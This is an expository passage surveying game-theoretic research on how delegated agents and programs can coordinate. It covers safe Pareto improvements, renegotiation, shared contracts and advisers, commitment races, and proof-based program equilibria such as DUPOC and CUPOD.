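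Some games have no harmless version of their worst outcome, and no known method for checking whether one exists stays fast for large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the parties more options by letting them play a game with tokens. The parties first commit to act in the real game according to the tokens. Each then writes down a token, and they reveal them together. In one example, a version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash, but one player can also concede, which gives the other 8 and the player who concedes 0. If the tokens are "dare" and "swerve", the second player concedes and the first transfers 3 of the 8 to them, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Two "dare" tokens lead to a random choice between crashing and both swerving, which is worth −2 to each player instead of −9.

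In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments of this kind made safe improvements much more common. If the players can also sell an outside party a bet on how the tokens will come out, a safe improvement exists in almost any game that is not zero-sum.

### Renegotiating after a failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals have no probabilities for what their delegates will do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether principals who do have such probabilities, and who want to maximize expected utility, would still choose safe improvements. In their setting each player submits a program that can read the other's. Such a program can include a default, which says how to bargain, and a renegotiation rule, which says what to do if bargaining fails. It works as follows:

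1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate. If it can't, run the default.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both renegotiation rules replace that outcome with the same better one, play the better one.
4. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

Suppose two people have assistants arrange a meeting between them. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot, expecting the other to give way. If both do this, renegotiation can still move them to the third slot.

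DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken a player's position, provided that players are certain nobody will punish them for it. If the two programs don't agree on a better outcome, the result is the same as without renegotiation. If they do agree, neither player loses and both may gain. The no-punishment assumption rules out a rival who reads the program, sees that it would compromise, and becomes more demanding.

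The players still have to agree on which better outcome to move to, and this could start the same dispute again. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other program's set. Under similar assumptions about punishment, players lose nothing by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each person. The players can't count on more, because with some beliefs each would still hold out for a larger share.

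Being able to read each other's programs can also make aggression more tempting, because it makes aggressive commitments more credible, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Renegotiation can add to the temptation by making failure less harmful. Suppose that in Chicken, two drivers who have both locked their wheels can renegotiate to get 1 each, the guaranteed minimum, instead of 0. If $p$ is the probability that the other driver locks, locking is then worth $5(1-p) + p$, which is more than the $4(1-p) + p$ from waiting unless the other driver is certain to lock. Both drivers will therefore lock their wheels every time and get 1 each, although they averaged 2.5 without renegotiation.

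This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare outcomes with and without renegotiation while holding the players' defaults fixed. The two countries are in a better position, because a standoff is worth as much to them as if both had refrained. Even if each parliament responded by appointing a commission that always demands the desert, each country would still get 1, compared with 0.75 in the symmetric equilibrium with armies.

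## Two agents that bind themselves to one shared computation

In the games so far, each principal had its own delegate. Two drivers in Chicken could instead act on the output of one computation that assigns one of them to go straight and the other to swerve. Two separate delegates cannot reliably arrange that, because each has to guess what the other will do.

### A digit that neither driver has computed

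Game theorists have studied this kind of arrangement since 1974, when Robert Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The players are free to disobey. Write $\mu(a,b)$ for the probability that the device tells player 1 to do $a$ and player 2 to do $b$, and $u_1$ for player 1's payoff. In a correlated equilibrium, for every instruction $a$ that player 1 might receive and every alternative $a'$,

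$$\sum_b \mu(a,b)\,u_1(a,b) \ge \sum_b \mu(a,b)\,u_1(a',b),$$

and the same holds for player 2. So a player who expects the other to obey never gains by disobeying, even after considering what their own instruction reveals about the other's.

A digit of pi that neither driver has computed can replace the device. The drivers agree that A goes straight and B swerves if the digit is odd, and that they do the reverse if it is even. Each driver's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, compared with 2.5 if each independently goes straight half the time. Once they know the digit, neither wants to disobey, because each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

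They still have to agree on the rule before either of them knows the digit. If B had already computed it, B would propose the rule only when it favoured B. Binding themselves also helps, even though neither wants to disobey the rule if the other obeys it. A driver who has just learned that the rule requires them to swerve could lock the wheel instead and hope that the other gives way, which would start a commitment race.

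The drivers can do slightly better if the device shows each of them only their own instruction. Suppose it picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both swerve, only A goes straight, or only B goes straight. Each driver then expects (4 + 5 + 1)/3, or about 3.33. A driver instructed to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and expects 2.5 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. But this fails if the drivers can run the whole computation themselves. When the result was for both to swerve, each would see that the other was going to swerve and would go straight.

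Two drivers who can read the whole output and are free to disobey can't average more than 3 each, because every output has to be an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In those equilibria, their payoffs add up to 6 if one goes straight and the other swerves, or to 5 if both choose at random. A computation that always tells both drivers to swerve would give them 4 each, but either could get 5 by disobeying, so they can get 4 each only if something binds them.

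### Handing over the wheel

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied one way to bind players without a court. Their *mediator* is a reliable party that offers to play on the players' behalf. Anyone can decline and play the game directly. The mediator announces in advance how it will play, and its actions can depend on who has accepted.

In Chicken, the mediator could promise to swerve for both drivers if both hand over the wheel and, if only one does, to go straight for that driver. If A hands over the wheel and B doesn't, B gets 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight. B gets 4 by handing over the wheel too. So if each driver expects the other to hand over the wheel, both will, and neither can then override the mediator's decision to swerve.

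The same idea works even better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where handing control to the mediator is never worse than playing directly. The mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over control, and defects for a player who does so alone. A player who hands over control therefore gets 3 if the other does too, and otherwise defects, as they would have done anyway. In Chicken, handing over control can be worse, because a player who does so alone crashes if the other goes straight, whereas swerving would have earned 1.

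Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly studied groups of players who might deviate together. They proved that mediators can prevent this in several classes of games where ordinary equilibria cannot. They assume that the mediator does what it has announced and knows who its clients are. Both assumptions are reasonable for a trading platform but harder to justify for agents that have never been in contact.

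### Contracts between strangers

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, has suggested in a series of forum comments that a shared computation could coordinate agents even without such a mediator. He calls the computation a *contract*, or an *adjudicator* if it is itself an agent. Each party lets the contract influence some part of its behaviour, whatever the contract concludes. The contract computes a policy that covers all the situations in which someone obeys it. Each party then works out what the policy requires in its own situation and does that.

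No theorem backs this proposal. Nesov has not given a formal model of it either, so the case for it rests on informal arguments.

One of these is that the output of a computation doesn't depend on who runs it or why. Nesov's example is that 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum, even if they get it wrong. A party's reasons for acting on a contract's output determine whether the contract influences that party, but not what that output is. Nesov was answering someone who worried that a small program would merely carry out the wishes of the large agent that ran it. The large agent can pick a program that suits it, or refuse to run any, but it can't change a given program's output.

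Another argument for a shared program is that both agents may be able to understand it completely if it is much smaller than they are. Two very capable agents can't simulate each other in full, since each would need more computing power than it has. Nesov suggests building the contract from the parties' common knowledge about each other, which can be far less than a full description of how either makes decisions. If that includes how much influence each party gives the contract, the contract can use this in its reasoning. It doesn't need complete information about the parties, just as people can act sensibly without knowing everything about their surroundings.

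Laws, social norms and moral principles are familiar examples. A norm against lying controls only a small part of what a person does, but it works in much the same way for millions of people, who can rely on each other's word without having met. Most of them follow it without calculating what each lie would gain them.

Nesov argues that a party should choose a contract based on the party's own values, but not on the specific consequences of obeying it, which the party usually can't know yet. An agent that sees the output before deciding whether to sign can still override it. In Chicken, such an agent would decline any contract that required both drivers to swerve. The contract may have its own values, which need not match those of anyone who signs it. But its policy can depend on who signs, so a party can influence that policy by being willing to sign some contracts and not others.

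Nesov regards commitment races as failures to establish a lasting contract. If both drivers have bound themselves to a computation that nobody has run, neither gains by thinking faster or locking the wheel first. This argument doesn't cover drivers who haven't yet bound themselves.

One participant asked how the idea would apply to a predictor in a distant region that has lost all contact with yours. The predictor will donate $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, but only $1,000 if you don't. Nesov answered that the fact that this predictor exists and you know about it serves as the contract, because it leads you to burn the money and the predictor to donate. He conceded that calling this fact a contract isn't much help here. Someone who trusts the prediction and cares about the charity can compare the two policies and see that burning the money brings the charity $999,000 more. He thinks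 contracts are more useful when the computation has to work out what to do in each situation, as people do when they apply a legal contract to a case its drafters didn't foresee.

### Three views of a digit

Nesov also uses contracts to explain why an agent might be updateless about mathematics. The hundredth decimal digit of pi is 9. Nesov imagines three agents negotiating a policy. O knows that this digit is odd, E is convinced that it is even, and U hasn't computed it.

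A two-way version of counterfactual mugging shows what they could gain. A predictor asks O for 10, and pays O 100 if it predicts that E would hand over 10 when asked. It treats E in the same way, depending on what O does. These are O's payoffs:

| | E would pay | E would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **O pays** | 90 | −10 |
| **O refuses** | 100 | 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that one of the players has a false belief about arithmetic. O gets 10 more by refusing, whatever E would do. E reasons the same way, so both refuse and O gets nothing. U doesn't know which of the two it will become, but it can see that a policy of paying yields 90 in either case and a policy of refusing yields 0. If O and E both act on U's conclusion, O pays 10 and receives 100, even though E exists only in the predictor's calculations.

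Nesov argues that O can sensibly bargain with E, even though E has the digit wrong. U understands E about as well as it understands O, so U has no grounds for dismissing E, and if O takes U seriously, it has to take E seriously too. He adds that an agent can observe something in a situation that turns out to be impossible. E is as sure of its digit as O is, and an agent that has just computed a digit can't rule out that it is the one the predictor is imagining.

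But it is not clear why O should take U seriously. O gets the 100 because E would listen to U, and O would do better still if E listened and O did not. In the ordinary, one-way game, O would only lose 10 by listening. Someone who thinks it irrational to pay in counterfactual mugging can reject the contract for the same reason. The three-way negotiation therefore explains what an updateless agent does, but gives a sceptic little reason to become one.

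Nesov's proposal is more helpful on how much an updateless agent should ignore. Demski's policy selection needs a single rule for when to choose, but Nesov would let the level of ignorance vary by contract. U has to use little enough information to represent all the parties, but enough to reach a decision within each party's limits on time and memory. Here it must not use the value of the digit, but it can use the rest of arithmetic and facts about how the predictor works. A contract about a different digit could use this one.

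This also means that the parties can keep cooperating after one learns what another will do. Soto had worried that an agent might think for too long and discover what the other party's program outputs, after which its own action would no longer be evidence about the other's. Nesov replied that the uncertainty that matters is the contract's, because the contract makes the decision. A party that already knows what the other will do can still do its part, much as an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can take one box after working out what the predictor did.

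An agent with many contracts would need some way to combine them. Nesov compares this to a language model, in which many small circuits each influence the choice of the next word, which suggests a weighted vote. It is unclear how such a vote would work with contracts that succeed only if everyone obeys them completely. If one contract requires a driver to swerve and another requires them to go straight, a compromise may be worse than either.

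### The adviser Z

Richard Ngo proposed something similar, which he called vague and speculative, for two agents that would gain by cooperating over a long and complicated series of actions. Two companies developing a product together are in this position. Each decides every week what to tell the other and which engineers to assign, and each could take advantage of the other in more small ways than any agreement could list. Ngo suggests that each agent could say, "if you follow the advice of person Z then I will too", instead of promising particular actions.

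Z should be someone both A and B consider fair and competent. If one company finds a loophole that neither foresaw, Z would advise against using it. A and B don't need to consult Z, as long as they can work out what Z would say. Z is a full delegate because A and B commit to following Z's advice even in situations they haven't yet imagined.

Ngo treats updateless choice as a special case. To find Z, he says, "keep forgetting information until you don't know if you're A or B". In counterfactual mugging, A and B are the same agent after heads and after tails, and Z can be their last common ancestor, the agent before the toss. That agent would advise paying. In Chicken, an adviser that has forgotten which driver it is would tell both to swerve. If it told each to go straight independently with probability $s$, each driver's expected payoff would be $4 - 2s - 2s^2$, which is largest when $s$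 is zero. If both drivers follow the advice to swerve, they get 4 each, though either would get 5 by going straight while the other swerved.

This description does not include when each agent committed, which is very important in policy selection. A and B only need to arrive at the same Z, even if they did not exist at the same time or share a past.

Nesov added that Z doesn't have to resemble A or B. It could start much smaller and easier to understand, then grow, perhaps until it was more capable than A and B were when they created it. To keep A and B coordinated, Z would have to remain one agent that takes account of both places, rather than split into two copies that lose track of each other.

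A and B don't need Total Trust in such a Z. A driver whose alternative is a random contest worth 2.5 could accept an adviser expected to give them 3, even if they would rather make some of the choices themselves.

### Is the other party bound?

Binding yourself to Z benefits you only if it makes the other party more likely to be bound. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where Z's output is that both players cooperate, if the other player has a 90% chance of following Z when you do and a 10% chance when you don't, following Z is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If the chance is 90% either way, following is still worth 2.7 but defecting is worth 4.6. Confidence that the other player will follow Z is therefore not enough reason to follow it, and can even make defecting more attractive.

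This is why Ngo's promise is conditional. Nesov's parties obey their contract unconditionally, but the contract can include the condition by specifying that a lone signatory defects. It then works like a mediator and requires information about who has signed.

The participant who raised the case of the distant predictor asked how you can know that a huge, messy agent will follow the contract, and that you won't have wasted resources on it. In repeated dealings, you can check what kind of contract the other side has offered and whether it has kept its side so far, but two agents that never meet can't do this.

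Nesov replied that each party should just follow the contract, and the contract should estimate who is likely to obey it without using what any one party knows about its own situation. It doesn't need to identify particular agents. For example, a contract to fund a project could have its followers contribute only if it estimates that there are at least a thousand of them. The questioner found this too abstract and "unmoored from particulars".

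One might remain unconvinced because a contract can specify the right choice for its followers even though each of them would earn more by leaving. Suppose a fraction $q$ of players follow a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the rest always defect. The players meet at random and can't tell each other apart. Followers average $3q$ if the contract has them cooperate and 1 if it has them defect, so they do better cooperating whenever more than a third of the players are followers. At $q = 0.4$, cooperating followers average 1.2, but defectors average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. A follower would therefore gain by leaving, unless that made others leave as well.

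Soto argues that agents may never learn how strongly their choices depend on each other. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob can read each other's programs, but the programs are too complicated for either to predict exactly. Alice considers making a commitment that she thinks Bob might like. She expects him to respond badly, based on rules of thumb she learned from studying other programs, so she doesn't commit. Bob, using his own rules of thumb, predicts that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither ever finds out who was right, because both predictions were about what would happen if Alice committed, and she didn't.

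Two agents who disagree about a digit of pi can settle the matter by computing it. They have no such way to check what Bob's program would have output if Alice's program had done something it never does. According to Soto, two logical inductors with unlucky starting points can stay stuck in this kind of disagreement forever, even as their beliefs about ordinary mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

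Talking may help less than expected. If Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut", he learns for certain that her program produces that sentence. He still has to judge whether the program would cooperate after hearing the word, and he may conclude from his rules of thumb that it wouldn't. Alice could also occasionally commit at random, which would let her discover that Bob reciprocates, but random actions can disrupt cooperation that is already working.

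Soto's preferred remedy is to combine the two agents' rules of thumb. If both agents are logical inductors, they could put all their traders into a single market, show it everything that either agent has observed, and use the resulting estimates. That market would itself be a shared computation, and Soto thinks it might be a natural one to settle on. Keeping only the traders that have done best in each market would take less computation. Either way, the agents trust that rules which predict ordinary mathematics well will also be good at judging what another program would have done. They also have to agree to the merger first, and whether they do may depend on the estimates they disagree about.

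Nesov thinks an agent can change these dependencies. If A wants to influence C, and C already acts on the output of some computation D, then A can start acting on D's output as well. D now has a reason to consider what A wants, because A's actions depend on D's output. People often influence strangers this way, by joining an organization the strangers already belong to. But D has to be able to tell that A is acting on its output, and A has to be right that C does too.

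### Finding the same adviser

If A and B can't communicate, each has to guess which Z the other will pick so that they choose the same one. Ngo says Z should be a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose independently because it stands out, even if it isn't the best. For example, two followers of the same religion could each ask what its central figure would advise.

If the drivers guess wrong and use different digits of pi, their actions are independent and they average 2.5, exactly what they would have got without the digits. Settling on an adviser that always outputs "swerve" is riskier, because a driver who follows it alone gets 1 if the other driver goes straight.

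Disagreements about fairness make it harder to settle on one adviser. The two AI systems that fought over 100 could each have named an impartial adviser, one who would award 50 to each system and another who would give 33 to the first and 67 to the second. Both advisers are fair by some reasonable standard, so the systems may still choose different advisers even if each forgets which system it is.

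Ngo addresses such problems by letting Z be a group. If A and B could forget what they know in several different orders, they could try every order and follow the combined advice of the resulting council. Members of different religions could follow whatever compromise their central figures would have reached. For the two AI systems, averaging the awards would give about 42 to the first and 58 to the second. But if each side can nominate a member, each has a reason to nominate an extreme one. An adviser who awarded the second system everything would shift the average to 25 and 75. The parties therefore also need to agree, without negotiating, on who can sit on the council.

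Nesov suggests that agents that have no contact with each other might find contracts among the simple programs that any agent would consider early on, much as separately trained neural networks can learn the same patterns in data. He recognizes that a contract simple enough for such agents to find may be too simple to coordinate them. It would have to reason in some detail about the situations they might be in, and each agent would have to be able to follow that reasoning to its conclusion.

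Critics of trade without contact also object that there are far too many possible partners. For every distant civilization that would reward you for some action, you can imagine another that would reward you for the opposite. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, since a god who rewards belief is only one of many possible gods. Defenders reply that every trade involves uncertainty, and that a large enough benefit can make up for a small chance of getting it. This reply works only if you can tell which action is more likely to bring the benefit. In counterfactual mugging, for example, adding a second predictor that rewards refusal can reverse the choice.

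### A race to refuse unequal terms

Ngo also hoped that his version would avoid commitment races. He argued that updateless agents race because each makes its own commitments separately and tries to make them early. If they consider only symmetric commitments, in which both follow the same Z, neither can gain by committing first.

Soto objected that this assumes the problem is already solved, because agents can also race over whether to accept only symmetric commitments. Suppose driver A will follow Z if B does, but will swerve if B has already locked the wheel. B then gets 5 by locking the wheel and only 4 by following Z, so B locks it. To make B prefer Z, A must commit, before learning what B did, to going straight and risking a crash if B locks the wheel. That is itself a commitment made in advance to influence a rival, and B could make one too, such as committing to ignore any driver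 who insists on equal terms.

Whether they reach an agreement then depends on their initial beliefs. Suppose a contract makes both drivers swerve if both have signed, and makes a lone signer go straight. Signing gets a driver 4 if the other signs and 0 if the other locks the wheel. A cautious driver who doesn't sign and swerves gets 1 either way, so signing is better if the other driver has more than a one in four chance of signing. Two drivers who both start above that level will sign, and two who both start below it will not. Soto made the more general point that agents will carry out a joint plan if they begin with enough confidence that the others will do their part, or if they think it safe to keep studying the plan until they have that confidence. An agent that fears losing bargaining power by thinking about the plan may never become confident enough.

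Soto doubted that following a shared contract could solve such conflicts in general, though he allowed that it might help agents who were already fairly nice to start cooperating. Nesov answered that he wasn't relying on niceness. He sees contracts as describing what coordination looks like once agents have it, and thinks a theory of coordination should explain how they establish it and how they should design the contracts. That doesn't answer Soto's objection, since the race takes place before there is a contract.

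*Boomerang* proposes a more practical approach, which is to slow the race down with a compulsory delay before any commitment binds. After the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what others have already decided. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight would have a chance to notice and withdraw. However, the delay creates new races. If A announces first and A's delay ends first, A can confirm while B is still waiting, and B then has to withdraw or crash. The protocol also doesn't help if a driver can bypass it and weld the steering wheel in place.

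## Programs that act on what they can prove about each other

Ngo's promise to follow an adviser if the other party does too makes one commitment depend on another, and such commitments can be circular. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises, because each shop would have to charge $50 less than the other. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have the opposite problem if each commits to doing whatever the other does. They could both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which.

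Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment depend on the text of the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. For example, a shop can safely promise to match the price printed in a competitor's advertisement, because it can read that price before either shop works out what it will charge.

In a *program game*, each player's program receives the other's code as input and outputs the player's action in an ordinary game. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) for a pair of programs that neither player would gain by changing alone. The idea is older. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, Howard reached it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Ariel Rubinstein included it in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz connects the idea to John von Neumann's observation that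 a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Each player in a program game is a principal, and the program it submits is its delegate. The player may know every line of its own program, but it hasn't seen the code that program will read, so it doesn't know which action it is committing to. It also has to give up the ability to override its program, because a player who could change the action after seeing the other program cooperate would always switch to defecting.

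### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest way for a program to achieve cooperation is to cooperate if the other program's text matches its own, character for character, and defect otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If only one does, CliqueBot defects, and the other player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching from CliqueBot, so the pair is a program equilibrium, even though cooperation is never an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

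Howard's program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. This lets it compare another program's text with its own without containing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another full copy, and so on. It checks that the other program begins with the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Howard published a working 37-line version in BASIC.

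Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With the payoffs used here, a defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 3 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17.

Two programs can recognize each other and cooperate even if they aren't identical. Howard made this point in reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, and so aren't playing a game. A program could compare only the part of the code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two programs could differ in every other way. A programmer can even write two programs that recognize and cooperate with each other but each defect against a copy of itself.

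### What matching programs can sustain

The same trick works in other games. Let $v_1$ be the lowest payoff that player 2 can hold player 1 to when player 1 makes the best possible reply:

$$v_1 = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{a_1} u_1(a_1, \sigma_2).$$

Here $a_1$ is an action of player 1, and $\sigma_2$ is a strategy of player 2 that may choose between actions at random. The number $v_2$ has the same definition with the players swapped. Both numbers are 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player can always defect, and in Chicken, where the other player can always go straight.

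Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least this minimum. For two players, the proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a pair of strategies that gives each player at least their minimum.
2. Write a program that contains both strategies. If the other program has the same text, it plays its own player's part of the pair. If not, it plays the strategy that holds the other player to their minimum.
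3. If both players submit this program, they get the chosen payoffs.
4. If one player submits a different program, the other's program holds that player to the minimum, which is no better than what they had.

A program equilibrium can't give a player less than the minimum, because the player could always submit a program that ignores its input and randomizes in the safest way. The other program can read the probabilities but not the result of the draw, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a two-player game this strategy guarantees the same minimum.

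Economists call results of this type *folk theorems*. The best known one concerns repeated games, where players can punish a defection in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but in that round the programs can punish a player for submitting the wrong program.

In Chicken, two programs that swerve for an exact copy and go straight otherwise get their players 4 each. The theorem also covers very unequal outcomes. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that, if the texts match, makes player 2 cooperate and makes player 1 defect with probability 0.6. Player 1 expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 and player 2 expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Player 2 would get at most 1 with any other program, so this is also an equilibrium. If player 1 can publish first, it will publish a program of this kind, and the players are back in a commitment race.

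Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In one of their games, each player can fight or relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. Players who randomize independently can't both expect more than 3.125, which they reach by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide which of them fights, they would expect 5 each.

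Two players can use their commitments to toss a coin that decides which of them fights, without a trusted third party. Each player picks 0 or 1 at random and includes it in their commitment. Player 1 fights if the two numbers match, and player 2 fights if they don't. Neither can change the odds as long as the other picks at random. Kalai and colleagues also let each player decline to commit and choose an action that the other's commitment can't depend on. They show that two players can still reach any payoffs available through coordination that give each player at least the minimum they can guarantee themselves.

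### An extra space in the code

CliqueBot's obvious weakness, as Howard pointed out, is that inserting a few spaces into the program creates a new type, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point with a comment added to the code, which doesn't change what the program does. If ten versions of CliqueBot are equally common, each meets its own version one time in ten and averages a payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 if everyone used the same text.

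The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance, much as two agents without contact have to settle on the same adviser. A program could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but Barasz and colleagues note that someone would then have to do all the reasoning about those programs beforehand.

It would be better if the program could work out for itself how the other will behave. It could run the other program, but two programs that do this may run each other forever. It could also look for a proof of what the other will do.

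### Defect unless there is a proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC reads the other program's code and searches every proof of up to $k$ characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. The search always ends because there are only finitely many strings that short. Barasz and colleagues had earlier studied a version with no length limit, which they called FairBot.

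When DUPOC plays against itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on. It seems that any proof would have to be infinitely long, so both searches would fail and both copies would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted that both copies would defect.

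In fact, the two copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this for the version without a length limit. The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text, so call them A and B:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that A and B both cooperate. It includes a proof that B cooperates, so A finds that and cooperates. B does the same. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make them both cooperate.
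2. Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then A and B both cooperate."
3. Suppose that L has a proof. Checking that proof step by step proves that L has one. Combining this with L itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
4. By step 1, both programs then do cooperate. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate.
5. But this is exactly what L says, so steps 1 to 4 are a proof of L.
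6. Since L has a proof, step 3 gives a proof that both programs cooperate. Both programs find it, and they cooperate.

Steps 2 to 6 are the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with cooperation as the statement being proved. Here the theorem lets two programs cooperate even though each does so only if it can prove the other will. In Troll Bridge, the same theorem leads an agent to avoid a safe bridge.

There is no regress, because L refers to itself directly instead of describing what A proves about what B proves about A. The proof also stays short, because the limit $k$ appears in it only as a number, and even a huge number takes few digits to write. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the proof fits within $k$ characters once $k$ is large enough.

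The same reasoning doesn't show that both copies defect, because DUPOC needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A proof that both copies defect would not make either of them defect, so step 1 would fail.

If DUPOC's formal system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, then DUPOC also never gets the payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, whatever program it faces. This is because DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*. The property also makes two copies of DUPOC a program equilibrium, since no program can get 5 against DUPOC, and 3 is the next best payoff.

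### The kinder program does worse

Critch and colleagues compare DUPOC with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CUPOD seems nicer because it never defects against a program that cooperates. If it can check only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it should find a proof and defect.

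Yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when $k$ is large. The proof is the same as for DUPOC with the two actions exchanged. A proof that both copies defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between organizations that show each other their internal rules. If each organization's rules make it cooperate once it knows the other will, a joint statement that both will cooperate might be enough to make it true. Only the rules bind the organizations, since the statement isn't a contract and adds no penalties. An organization would not be bound if its directors could set the rules aside on seeing the other cooperate. Organizations that have been cooperating mainly because they knew too little to predict a defection could instead start to defect once they inspect each other.

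DUPOC against CUPOD is harder to work out. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. If the programs were exact mirror images, they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. But exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not exchange them inside the proof checker it uses, so the searches might differ. For example, one proof might be slightly longer than its mirror image.

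Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved this by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. The system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, plus one symbol for each action. An extra axiom, included in both orders, states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two action symbols therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

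DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. These two statements are symmetric, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail for every value of $k$, and each program takes its default action, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

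For large $k$, the payoffs are as follows, with the row program's payoff first:

| | DUPOC | CUPOD | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CUPOD** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Against these four programs, a player never does worse with DUPOC than with CUPOD. DUPOC gets 5 against CUPOD without searching for a way to exploit it. CUPOD will cooperate, but DUPOC can't find a proof of this within its limit, so DUPOC defects.

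Duclaux and colleagues checked all this with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the project uses needs to check only ten definitions and the theorem statements. The work also fills a gap in the earlier argument by Critch and colleagues, who had assumed that a formal system can verify one of its own proofs in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for two copies of DUPOC to cooperate.

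They also found a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". DIMCID defects against everyone when $k$ is large, although Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. It defects for much the same reason that an agent reasoning by proof can take $5 instead of $10. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "if I cooperate" false, which is enough to prove the statement it is looking for. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect.

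### Do different programs cooperate with each other?

If two players each submit a robust program but choose different kinds, they could still defect, as two versions of CliqueBot do. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, checked this for four programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma: DUPOC, two other programs that use proofs, and one that usually runs its opponent and copies the result. Any two of the four cooperate and form an equilibrium if their settings are suitable. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

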